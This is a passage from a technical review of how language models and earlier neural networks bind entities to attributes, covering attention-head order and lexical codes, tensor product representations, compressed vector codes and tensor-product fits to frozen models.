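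Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first encodes order, as +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, and the other encodes something unrelated. When the orders match, the top-left entry of the outer product qkᵀ is always +1, and when they differ, it is always −1. If the other entries have the same averages in both cases, the difference is

| | Key: order | Key: other |
| --- | --- | --- |
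| Query: order | 2 | 0 |
| Query: other | 0 | 0 |

This leaves only the interaction between order in the query and order in the key. In a real model, the matrix is much larger and the relevant directions may not line up with its coordinates. The *singular value decomposition*, a standard factorisation, finds matched directions in the queries and keys. The *rank* of the code is the number of these directions needed to account for 99 percent of the matrix's squared size.

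On their artificial task, the method recovered the correct ranks when the head had enough dimensions to keep its two codes apart, but got them wrong when it had too few and the codes overlapped. The method also finds only the distinctions that the experimenter thought to contrast.

Lee and colleagues then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using texts with nine objects in nine boxes. In Llama, they selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. For the order code, they contrasted the correct box with the other boxes while always asking about the same object in a shuffled list. For the lexical code, they compared a text in which the jam is in Box Z with a copy in which the pen is in Box Z. The box and its rank are the same in both texts, and only the object changes.

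The order code usually had a rank of 2 or 3 and the lexical code a rank of 9 or 10. The ranks levelled off as the number of objects increased. Ten directions are too few to give every noun its own perpendicular direction, so the lexical code probably places some words close together. The estimate for order may include one direction too many, because the correct box was always paired with the same object and so differed from the others in more than its position in the order.

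To test the codes, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 new texts and swapped the order part of the keys, the lexical part or both between the correct box and another box. The questions asked about different objects from those used to find the order code. Swapping either part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions had a negligible effect. Since a score is the query multiplied by a key, splitting the query into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder also splits the score into three numbers that add up to it exactly. The remainder was not zero, so these heads use other information too.

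These tests measured attention, which does not always determine the answer. In Oh and Demberg's experiments on Gemma 2, changing the labels in the keys at the boxes switched the heads' strongest attention in 42 percent of cases but hardly changed the relative scores of the two possible answers. Changing the labels at the objects switched attention in only 35 percent of cases but had a large effect on the scores.

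### How much of this is tagging?

The order index fits the description of a binding ID, an abstract mark that both members of a pair share. The lexical mechanism works without such a mark, because the activation at "ale" includes a trace of "Ann". It closely resembles the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in multiple-choice questions, which looked like an exception at the time. In the middle of a long list, the lexical mechanism is one of the main ways a model finds the answer. In the reflexive mechanism, the two words share a pointer to one of them.

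Tag swaps worked almost perfectly in texts with two pairs, where one pair comes first and the other last, because the positional signal is strongest at the ends. The swaps would have left any lexical trace in place, since tags averaged over many names contain nothing specific to Alice. After a swap, "France" would have had Bob's tag but might still have contained a trace of "Alice". The tag evidently outweighed any such trace in these texts, but the same swap should often fail in the middle of a list of 20, where the positional signal is weaker. Zhou's averaged vectors worked less often than the differences taken from each individual list, possibly because they also left lexical traces in place.

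### Long texts and wrong answers

The filler experiments suggest how these mechanisms might fail. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, with up to 500 tokens in each gap. The balance between the mechanisms was stable at first. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened, while the positional signal gained some influence but became more blurred. At about 10,000 tokens of filler in total, hardly any positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

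They suggest that this could explain the *lost-in-the-middle* effect, in which models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near the beginning or end. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment shows which signal prevails after a patch, not how often the model makes mistakes on unaltered texts.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It derives the effect mathematically from the architecture of deep transformers, in which the middle of the text has less influence on the output even before training. In the first 100 training steps of a small Qwen2 model, the dip in the middle deepened relative to the influence of the last tokens. Blurred order codes could then be one result of a more general weakness. A single cause may not explain every case, because the effect varies. According to the literature review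 in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, and the bias changes with the task and the length of the text.

Length alone can be harmless. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth in a text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 even with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, similar statements about other things also did little damage. Across five small models, accuracy was at least 0.97 when no other statement was about the river, and between 0.25 and 0.52 when at least one gave the river a different code. A text that gives the river two codes has no single right answer, so the lower accuracy does not show a failure to keep entities apart.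 Liu's question also repeats the wording of the statement, which should suit a lexical mechanism.

Filler text lowers recall more when the model has to remember many entity-attribute pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested this by listing entities with a one-word task for each, adding filler, and asking for one entity's task. With a single pair, 256 tokens of filler lowered recall by about 14 percent in the median model and by less than 2 percent in Qwen2.5 1.5B. With eight pairs, the median recall of eight models fell from 0.54 to 0.20, not far above the 0.125 expected from guessing among the listed tasks.

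They also measured how many pairs a model can handle before its recall drops halfway to chance. Among 11 models with at most 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size multiplied it by about 1.8. But larger models did not always handle more pairs. On a coarser version of the measure, Pythia models reached the halfway point at between 3 and 6 pairs, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion.

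Ravulapalli and Chadha's analysis of errors only partly supports the positional account. An entity's place in the list helped predict whether the model would answer wrongly, while the overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. But a blurred positional signal should make the model confuse neighbouring entities, and the wrong answers came from neighbouring positions no more often than chance. Recall was also best at the start of the list and did not recover at the end. They suggest that the filler between the list and the question may have removed the advantage of the last items.

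A model can answer wrongly even when it still has the correct pairing. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained linear probes to read the correct task from the activation at the end of a question about eight pairs. On questions that the models got wrong, the probes were right 32 percent of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the listed tasks. In some of these cases, a correct signal may have reached the final token but been outweighed by a stronger wrong one, though the probes can't show which of the three mechanisms supplied either signal.

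## Which codes could bind attributes inside a single vector?

Tags, order indices and pointers help attention choose between items at different tokens. If one activation holds the colours of both the square and the circle, adding a tag to each colour doesn't help, because the sum is the same whichever tag goes with which colour. Researchers proposed codes that avoid this problem long before transformers existed, partly in response to a philosophical critique of neural networks.

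### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain thought. In what they call a classical system, such as a program that manipulates formulas, the symbol "A and B" contains the symbol "A", and the program's operations depend on how the parts fit together. In a network, one unit might stand for "A and B" and another for "A", and activity in the first might cause activity in the second. But the first unit has no part that stands for "A", even though our label for it contains an "A".

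Fodor and Pylyshyn considered representing the belief that John loves Mary as a set of features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. These features distinguish John's loving Mary from Mary's loving John. But adding the features for "Bill hates Sally" gives a set that also fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would separate the two cases, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. They cite an estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe.

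Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, an abstract general-purpose computer, and so can process structured symbols. But they argued that a network either lacks structured representations or has them because it implements a classical machine, in which case the classical machine, rather than the network, explains thought.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a reply. He treats a structure as a set of *roles*, such as "agent" or "first letter", each with a *filler*, such as John or the letter *a*. If the fillers have vectors f₁, …, fₙ and the roles have vectors r₁, …, rₙ, the *tensor product representation* of the structure is

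T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ.

As in the earlier matrix of values and keys, f ⊗ r is an outer product, with one row for each coordinate of the filler and one column for each coordinate of the role.

If the shapes themselves are the roles instead of labels, with square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1), and the colours are again red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), the two scenes give the same matrices as before. Writing each matrix as a list of its rows,

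- red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]
- blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ circle = [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

*Unbinding* a role means multiplying the matrix by the role's vector to retrieve the filler, as the query for a label did earlier.

With these simple vectors, each entry of the matrix stands for one combination. For example, the top-left entry is 1 when there is a red square. This is the code that gives every pair its own vector. Smolensky shows that many earlier networks used special cases of his scheme, with either one unit per combination or a separate group of units for each role. The general scheme also allows overlapping vectors, so similar roles can have similar representations.

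### When does unbinding work?

If the circle's vector is (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the square's vector is 0.6, and the matrix for the red square and blue circle becomes [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. Multiplying this matrix by the square's vector gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 times blue. When role vectors have length one, the result includes each wrong filler multiplied by the cosine between its role and the role being looked up.

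A different query removes the error. The vector u = (1, −0.75) has a product of 1 with the square's vector and 0 with the circle's, so multiplying the matrix by u gives (1, 0), exactly red. In general, a query uⱼ that has a product of 1 with rⱼ and 0 with all the other roles gives

Tuⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢ(rᵢ · uⱼ) = fⱼ.

Such queries exist whenever the role vectors are *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Exact recovery can still be sensitive to noise. The query u has length 1.25, so it multiplies random noise in the matrix by 1.25. If the cosine between the roles were 0.95, the exact query would multiply the noise by 3.2.

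A third shape's role vector can't be linearly independent of the first two, because the role vectors have only two coordinates. If the triangle is (0, 1), the circle is 0.6 × square + 0.8 × triangle. Any query whose dot product is 1 with the square and 0 with the triangle therefore has a dot product of 0.6 with the circle, so the answer includes 0.6 times the circle's colour.

With more coordinates, the errors are smaller and build up gradually. Smolensky calculated that if the roles are random unit vectors with N coordinates, and each role's own vector serves as its query, the average intrusion from another role is √(2/π(N − 1)). With 1,000 coordinates, that is about 2.5 percent. At that rate, the expected intrusions add up to the strength of the correct filler at about 40 pairs. This estimate is pessimistic because intrusions can be positive or negative and partly cancel. Smolensky calls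 this gradual buildup of errors *graceful saturation*. By contrast, a network with a separate group of units for each of four letters has no units for a fifth.

### Choosing the roles

Multiplication alone does not solve the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. If the roles are just "agent" and "patient", both pairs of beliefs give the people the same sum:

John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient + Bill ⊗ agent + Sally ⊗ patient.

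Smolensky describes the same confusion for strings of letters. With the roles "first" and "second", adding the representations of *ab* and *cd* gives the same result as adding those of *ad* and *cb*. Roles defined by the neighbouring letter, such as "before *b*", avoid this.

A role can also be a product itself. Smolensky interprets an existing network by McClelland and Kawamoto in this way, with roles that combine a verb and a part in the action. Applied to the example, this gives

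John ⊗ loves ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ loves ⊗ patient + Bill ⊗ hates ⊗ agent + Sally ⊗ hates ⊗ patient.

Exchanging Mary and Sally now changes the sum. The network doesn't have to learn a separate feature for John as the agent of loving, because it can compute that vector from three vectors it also uses elsewhere. This largely answers the objection about the number of features. But if John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally, the sum is again ambiguous about who loves whom, and the network needs something else, such as an order index, to separate the two events.

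Smolensky answers the dilemma by denying that such a network merely implements a classical machine. In his view, its activity can be usefully described in terms of symbols, but many soft constraints act in parallel to produce it, and the network doesn't apply rules step by step. A tensor product representation also contains its parts only as terms in a sum, a looser kind of containment than Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

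### A product that is also a sum

Tensor products are compatible with linear representation even though they involve multiplication, because the multiplication happens within each pair and the activation is a plain sum over pairs. If the role is fixed, reading the filler is linear too. In the first example, a linear probe for "the square is red" needs only the top-left entry of the matrix. With the overlapping shapes, the probe can use weights of 1 and −0.75 on the two entries in the top row.

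If the question can be about any shape, the role is no longer fixed, so the network must multiply the stored matrix by a query that depends on the question. This product is bilinear, like an attention score.

The choice of roles also affects what a linear probe can read. The probe can read the square's colour when the shapes are the roles, but not with the earlier roles of "first shape" and "first colour".

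### Fitting the code into a smaller vector

Tensor products quickly become large. If fillers and roles have n coordinates each, binding a filler to one role takes n² numbers, and binding it to two takes n³. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) calculate that storing sentence structures five levels deep takes about 30 billion numbers if each vector has 128 coordinates. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has room for a 64 × 64 matrix, or a three-way product of vectors with only 16 coordinates each.

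Wattenberg and Viégas sort most proposals for binding into three classes: matrices, tensor products and their compressed forms, and references across tokens. In *matrix binding*, each role has its own matrix. An ordered pair (x, y) becomes

r = Ax + By,

which has no more coordinates than x or y. If A and B are random rotations of a space with many dimensions, the vector for "red" after A is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "red" after B. A probe can look for either one, though with some noise, since twice as many vectors now share the space.

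This code suits transformers because each attention head applies a fixed matrix to whatever it copies. If one head copied the square's colour to a token and another copied the circle's, the two colours could remain distinguishable in the sum. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the matrices as writing to *slots* that may overlap. They caution that a single head's matrix can carry only part of a vector's information, and that different heads are not guaranteed to write in nearly perpendicular directions.

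Compressed products start from the outer product and reduce it to a vector of the original length. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) uses *circular convolution*, which adds up groups of entries in the outer product. For a role c and a filler x with n coordinates each, the result is

tⱼ = Σₖ cₖxⱼ₋ₖ,

where the indices wrap around after n.

The two-shape example shows how the codes differ. In this example, matrix binding uses a matrix for the square that leaves a colour unchanged and a matrix for the circle that rotates it by 90 degrees, which turns red into (0, 1) and blue into (−1, 0). Convolution uses the original colour and shape vectors.

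| Scene | Tensor product | Circular convolution | Matrix binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red square, blue circle | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square, red circle | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Both red | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Both blue | [[0, 0], [1, 1]] | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Convolution distinguishes the first two scenes but not the last two. The rotation code gives all four scenes different vectors, using half as many numbers as the tensor product. A linear probe can read the square's color from this code, because the square is red whenever the first number minus the second is greater than −1. But this works only because every scene contains both shapes. A blue square alone and a red circle alone would both have the vector (0, 1).

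Plate makes such collisions unlikely by using random vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. To retrieve a filler, he applies an approximate inverse of the convolution,

yⱼ = Σₖ cₖtₖ₊ⱼ.

The terms that contain cₖ² add up to roughly xⱼ, and the other terms act as noise. A *clean-up memory*, which stores all the known items, then picks the one most similar to the noisy result. Plate estimates that a vector with 512 coordinates can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. This works because recognising an item among known candidates takes much less information than reconstructing it.

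Circular convolution, like any other linear compression of a tensor product, is also a form of matrix binding, because for a fixed role it multiplies the filler by a fixed matrix. In general matrix binding, a network must learn a new matrix for each role, but in a compressed product the role's vector determines the matrix, so a new role needs only a new vector.

### How good can a compressed code be?

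Plate's method is one of many. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) tests eleven implementations of this family of codes. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, looked for the best possible one. They considered all codes of the form

cₖ = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼₖaᵢbⱼ,

which multiply coordinates of the two vectors and add up the products with fixed weights P. Both tensor products and circular convolution have this form. They measured the mean squared error of the retrieved vector, on a scale where always answering with zeros would score 1.

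Circular convolution has an error of 1/2 when a single pair is compressed to the length of one of its members. Hiratani and Sompolinsky numerically optimised the weights for 48-coordinate vectors from ten random starting points, and the error converged to 1/5 each time. The optimised weights had a hidden structure of 8 × 8 blocks, which matches multiplication of *octonions*, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. The corresponding solution in two dimensions is ordinary complex multiplication, and the rotation code in the table is an example, apart from a scaling factor.

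The advantage disappears when the vector stores many pairs. If the compressed vector is much shorter than the full tensor product, no code of this form does significantly better than one with random weights. For a single pair, the sum a + b would do better than any of these codes, since subtracting b recovers a exactly, but the sum has the swap problem when there is more than one pair.

A geometric bound that Pence and colleagues cite may explain why clever designs gain so little. If N unit vectors share D dimensions, with N larger than D, their average squared overlap is at least (N − D)/(D(N − 1)). For 1,000 vectors in 128 dimensions, that is 0.0068. Random vectors average 1/128, or 0.0078, so a better design can reduce the overlap only slightly.

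Pence and colleagues therefore give up exact unbinding. They represent each filler as several vectors, remove from each vector the component along the directions reserved for the role, and multiply the results together. One can then check the stored sum to see whether red is stored for the square, but can find which colour is stored only by trying every colour. They argue that this loses little in practice, since other methods also search a list of known items to clean up their results.

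References across tokens avoid the compression problem because each item has its own vector. Besides tags and pointers, Wattenberg and Viégas also count relations that exist only between two activations as references. In the language model BERT, for example, the squared distance between two words' activations, after a fixed linear transformation, is approximately the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree.

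The table compares the options for fillers and roles with n coordinates.

| Code | Size | Errors | Reading the filler of a role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vector per pair | One dimension per possible pair for independent vectors | None if the vectors are independent | One linear probe per pair |
| Tensor product | n² | None if the roles are independent | Multiply by the role's query |
| Matrix binding | n | Grow with the number of pairs | Linear probe for each filler after the role's matrix |
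| Circular convolution | n | Grow with the number of pairs | Approximate inverse, then clean-up |
| References across tokens | n for each token | Depend on how distinct the references are | Compare activations, as attention does |

### One concept, several features

These codes matter for researchers who try to list the concepts in a network. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a dictionary of vectors, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that binding could make one concept appear several times in the dictionary.

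Suppose a network has m concepts with vectors v₁, …, vₘ and uses matrix binding to store ordered pairs as x + Ay. A good dictionary method will probably find 2m features, the original vectors and their transformed versions Av₁, …, Avₘ, so "red in the first position" and "red in the second position" will look like unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo features*. Compressed outer products can produce even more features, because each combination of two concepts can have its own vector. With 1,000 concepts, matrix binding gives 2,000 features, while a compressed outer product can give up to a million.

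Many of those combinations would be too rare for the method to find. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough, while "inspiring architecture" is not. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this multiplication in a small language model that Bricken and colleagues analysed. The dictionary of features for that model contained one feature for prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions.

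Such a dictionary would resemble the unstructured list that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to, with "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient" as separate entries that have only their labels in common. But the network might compute one from the other with the same matrix it uses for Mary and Bill. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest checking whether a single linear transformation maps many features onto their apparent duplicates, which would be strong evidence of binding by matrices. They present the warning as a conjecture based on an idealised network with random, sparse concepts.

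### A transformer built by hand

A transformer can carry out structured processing with codes of this kind if someone sets its weights by hand. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built one that learns a pattern from an example in its input and applies it to new material. For instance, if the example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The task also includes patterns of random symbols, which can't be completed from knowledge of English.

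Smolensky and colleagues wrote the procedure as a list of rules, each checking the values of some variables and setting the values of others. They translated the rules into operations with queries, keys and values, and then into network weights. They used tensor products to encode variables and their values as vectors. They also proved that the rule language can express any computation a Turing machine can perform.

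The network is a modified transformer in which attention selects discretely instead of taking weighted averages. It shows that this type of architecture can use tensor products to process structured symbols. Smolensky and colleagues explicitly leave open how training produces networks that can do such tasks, and offer their design as a source of hypotheses about what trained models do.

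## Do trained networks use tensor-product codes?

A transformer with weights set by hand can process tensor products, but training might lead a network to some other code. Zhang and McCoy propose that trained networks do represent structured inputs as tensor products. For the list 2, 1, 7, a sum over concepts gives v(2) + v(1) + v(7). Their *tensor product representation hypothesis* gives

h = f(2) ⊗ r(1st) + f(1) ⊗ r(2nd) + f(7) ⊗ r(3rd).

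The number 2 has the same filler vector in every position in a list, and the first position has the same role vector whichever number is there.

### Fitting a tensor product to a frozen network

An activation is a list of numbers with no visible rows and columns, so Zhang and McCoy test a looser version of the hypothesis. They write the matrix out as one long vector, which the operation vec does, and apply a learned linear map:

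ĥ = W vec(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The experimenter decides which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring ĥ as close as possible to the network's activation, without changing the network. The researchers call this formula a *tensor product encoder*. Below, "the fit" means a trained encoder.

They first applied it to six small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single vector at each step. Each network had learned to copy or reverse lists of six numbers from a vocabulary of 20. The first half of the network, the encoder, compressed the list into a vector, and the second half, the decoder, produced the output from that vector alone. The network therefore had to store all six numbers in one vector rather than at separate tokens.

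When Zhang and McCoy gave the decoder the fit's vector instead of the real one, it got the whole list right 99.97 percent of the time. On average, the fit accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the activations (R² = 0.94). It accounted for only 83 percent in one reversing network, but that network's decoder still made no mistakes, so the missing variation didn't matter for the task.

They then used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations, five verbs and the roles subject, verb and object. For three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search, R² was between 0.90 and 0.94. For language models, they fitted the last layer's activation at the full stop, and R² was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that these scores are lower because language models aren't trained specifically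 to represent the whole sentence at the full stop.

### From lists of letters to a language model's whole input

McCoy and colleagues applied the same kind of fit to a wider range of networks. They trained four architectures to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten networks for each combination of architecture and task. One architecture was a transformer whose decoder had access to only one of the encoder's vectors, so that vector had to hold the whole list.

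The results depended on the choice of roles. With roles that count each letter's position from both ends, the decoder's average accuracy on the fitted vectors was above 99 percent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 percent in the other. Roles based on the neighbouring letters always did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 positional ones. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a sum over concepts, worked poorly, but it did much better for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where input order is irrelevant.

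McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a list or sentence from the activation at its full stop, then gave the decoder the vector from the tensor-product fit instead. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, the decoder recovered every sentence. For sentences with varied grammar, fits based on each word's position, counted from both ends, did better than fits based on grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to output a parse of the sentence. The activation at the full stop apparently stores word order more than grammar.

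With varied sentences, the decoder often did better on the fit's vectors than on the real activations it was trained on. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, it scored 96 percent on the fit's vectors and 71 percent on the real activations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the activations have a symbolic structure that the fit implements exactly and the model only imperfectly. But the fit also computes its vectors from the sentence itself, so they can include words and positions that the real activations have lost.

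Their largest experiment used GPT-OSS itself as the decoder, on arithmetic, syllogisms, Python code and three grammatical transformations. They replaced the activations in every layer, at every input token that varied between examples, with fitted approximations and had the model answer. The best fit treated each token's activation as a sum over that token and all earlier ones, with roles that depended on what both tokens did in the task. With this fit, the model's accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points lower than with its original activations. Fits that treated each activation as representing only its own token did worse, which suggests that many activations hold several pairs.

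### Reading and editing with the same fit

Zhang and McCoy show that one fit can take the place of four methods that researchers normally apply separately. The simplest is the *additive analogy*. Changing the second number in 2, 1, 7 from 1 to 5 should change the activation by

W vec((f(5) − f(1)) ⊗ r(2nd)),

whatever the other numbers are. The activation for 2, 1, 7, minus that for 3, 1, 0, plus that for 3, 5, 0, should therefore equal the one for 2, 5, 7. In the small networks, the closest activation to this result was the right one in 99.2 percent of cases. Differences calculated from the fit worked at least as well, and they needed only the first of the three activations.

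The fit also gives a linear probe for a single role. Starting from an activation h, the experimenter subtracts b, applies an approximate inverse of W, unbinds the role and compares the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one probe that needs no separate training. For EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject correctly in 100 percent of sentences, compared with 99.8 percent for an ordinary trained probe. For ModernBERT, it was correct in 89.6 percent, compared with 99.3 percent for the trained probe.

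Zhang and McCoy build a sparse autoencoder by creating one feature for each combination of word and role, 159 in all. The feature for "actor as subject" measures how closely the unbound subject matches "actor". These autoencoders reconstructed the activations with an average R² of 0.96. For Qwen3-8B, the score was 0.99, although the fit had reached only 0.71. An autoencoder takes the activation as input, so it can preserve variation that the words do not predict, while the fit uses only the words.

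The fourth method is activation patching. The prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should be completed with "linguist", and a second prompt replaces "linguist" with "actor". Zhang and McCoy took the activation from one prompt and used the fit to calculate what it would have been with the other subject. Across layers and tokens, the effects of these constructed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at r = 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

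This near-perfect match is weak evidence about binding, because only the subject changes. A plain sum over concepts also predicts that replacing "linguist" with "actor" adds v(actor) − v(linguist). Testing binding requires moving a word from one role to another.

In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtract the fitted vector for "polite" as the object's adjective, and add the fitted vector for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model should then respond as if the economists were polite. In a task that asked for the sentence in the present tense, such edits worked for 98.0 percent of adjectives, 89.2 percent of prepositional phrases and 95.8 percent of relative clauses. Across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3 percent.

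They also tried editing only the activation at the word itself. This was almost enough to replace one word with another, but it worked much less well for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token and to spread information about its role over later tokens.

### What could the fit imitate?

All of this would also work if the network had learned an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role. For a fixed role r, the fit turns a filler into its contribution by a linear map, which we can write as a matrix Mᵣ:

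W vec(f ⊗ r) = Mᵣf.

A sentence then becomes

ĥ = M_subject f(linguist) + M_verb f(see) + M_object f(chef) + b,

which is matrix binding. If the role vectors are linearly independent, these matrices can be anything at all, because W can unbind each role exactly and then apply whatever matrix we like. The fit is therefore a separate linear map for each role, applied to shared word vectors.

If the word vectors are linearly independent as well, even the sharing places no limit on the result. Give each word a vector with a single 1 in its own coordinate. Multiplying M_subject by the vector for "linguist" now simply picks out one column of the matrix, and that column can contain any numbers. For every possible table of vectors p(word, role), some setting of the fit gives

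ĥ = p(linguist, subject) + p(see, verb) + p(chef, object) + b.

This is an arbitrary sum over pairs, so the vectors for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" can have nothing in common. McCoy and colleagues make the same point in an appendix.

Whether a fit has this freedom depends on its dimensions. The first three rows of the table come from Zhang and McCoy's experiments, and the others come from experiments by McCoy and colleagues.

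| Inputs | Fillers | Filler dimensions | Roles | Role dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists of numbers | 20, plus a few markers | 64 | 9 | 64 |
| Sentences, embedding models and patching | 82 | 128 | 3 | 4 |
| Sentences, language models at the full stop | 82 | 256 | 3 | 4 |
| Lists of letters | 26 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Lists of nouns | 300 | 300 | 12 | 100 |
| Subject-verb-object sentences | 96 | 100 | 3 | 100 |

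The fit for lists of letters is the only one with too few dimensions to make all its filler and role vectors linearly independent, and it falls only slightly short. In the patching experiment, W has 128 × 4 = 512 columns, while a table with one vector for each combination of word and role would need 159, so the fit is more flexible than the table it is supposed to improve on.

High scores still show that the contributions of subject, verb and object mostly add up, more completely in the embedding models than in the language models. If a network had given every sentence a vector that depended on the whole combination of the three, no sum of vectors for word-role pairs would have fitted it. The scores don't show that the network builds its vector for "linguist as subject" from a vector for "linguist". The four derived methods don't show this either, because each would work equally well if the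 pairs had unrelated vectors, provided those vectors were linearly independent.

Even a fit with fewer dimensions could not show that a network uses the tensor product in particular. McCoy and colleagues note that circular convolution and the other well-known compressed codes are also special cases of the formula with W. They accept this ambiguity because they claim only that the network combines roles with fillers by multiplication and adds up the results, which all these codes do.

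### Pairs that the fit has never seen

Shared word vectors allow predictions that a table of unrelated ones does not. Suppose that the word vectors have two coordinates, and that sentences with these words as objects show f(fox) to be halfway between f(cat) and f(dog). Since M_subject is linear,

M_subject f(fox) = ½ M_subject f(cat) + ½ M_subject f(dog).

The fit can therefore predict the vector for "fox as subject" from the other two animals, even if no fox was a subject in its training data. With a third coordinate, f(fox) could be linearly independent of the others, and the training data would then not determine the vector for "fox as subject".

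McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on two networks whose codes they had built. One encoded lists as tensor products of random vectors, and the other used an unrelated random vector for each pair. When the fit included all the pairs, it reproduced both codes almost perfectly. On pairs left out of the fit, it succeeded for the first network and failed completely for the second.

Zhang and McCoy withheld one number from each list position, for example 2 from the first and 7 from the second. On lists with at least one withheld pair of number and position, the decoder averaged 94 percent accuracy, with an R² of 0.93. Accuracy ranged from 82 percent for a copying network to 100 percent for two others. But when a list has only one withheld pair, a decoder might place the number by elimination, since the other five positions are already taken.

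Their test with sentences withheld from the fit every sentence with any of seven nouns as the subject or any of seven others as the object. For the three embedding models, average R² was 0.95 on sentences with these withheld noun-role pairs and 0.97 on the rest. This test also has a weakness, because if a noun contributes mostly the same vector in both roles, the fit can score well while mispredicting the smaller part that marks the role. They did not run the test on language models.

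McCoy and colleagues did, and their standard accounts for guessing by elimination. If a list contains n withheld pairs, a decoder that knows which items are left over but not where they go will place them all correctly once in n! attempts. That is half the time for two pairs and once in 120 for five. For the full stops, they used lists of five nouns, and sentences that join two simple subject-verb-object clauses with "and", which have four nouns to place correctly.

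The fits clearly beat this standard in all seven language models, apart from the first layer of some. They also beat it in nearly all the small networks and in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

The success at the full stops depended on a penalty that pushes the fit to use fewer dimensions. In preliminary tests with five withheld pairs, accuracy in the layers tested from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 percent with it. So a fit can reproduce the pairs it was fitted to while its vectors for new pairs are useless, as the argument about dimensions implies. The penalty doesn't create the shared structure, since the same procedure failed on the network with unrelated vectors.

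This is the best evidence that language models build such codes themselves. However, McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs from the fit but not from the networks' training, so the results don't show that a network could handle a word in a role the word never filled during training. They note that networks often fail at this, and suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations it includes.

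The other limit is that when an activation holds only one pair, this method also counts adding a tag to the content as a tensor product. If a filler vector is (c, 1), with content c and a constant 1, then W can turn its product with role r into c + tᵣ, where tᵣ is a tag for that role. This is the additive code that Feng and Steinhardt proposed, and the fit would extend it to unseen pairs. In the tests of ordinary transformers on lists of letters, each activation needed to hold only one letter, so the results don't distinguish multiplication from tagging. Results for single vectors that hold a whole list or sentence do distinguish them, because a sum of tagged items loses the pairing.

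### Position as magnitude

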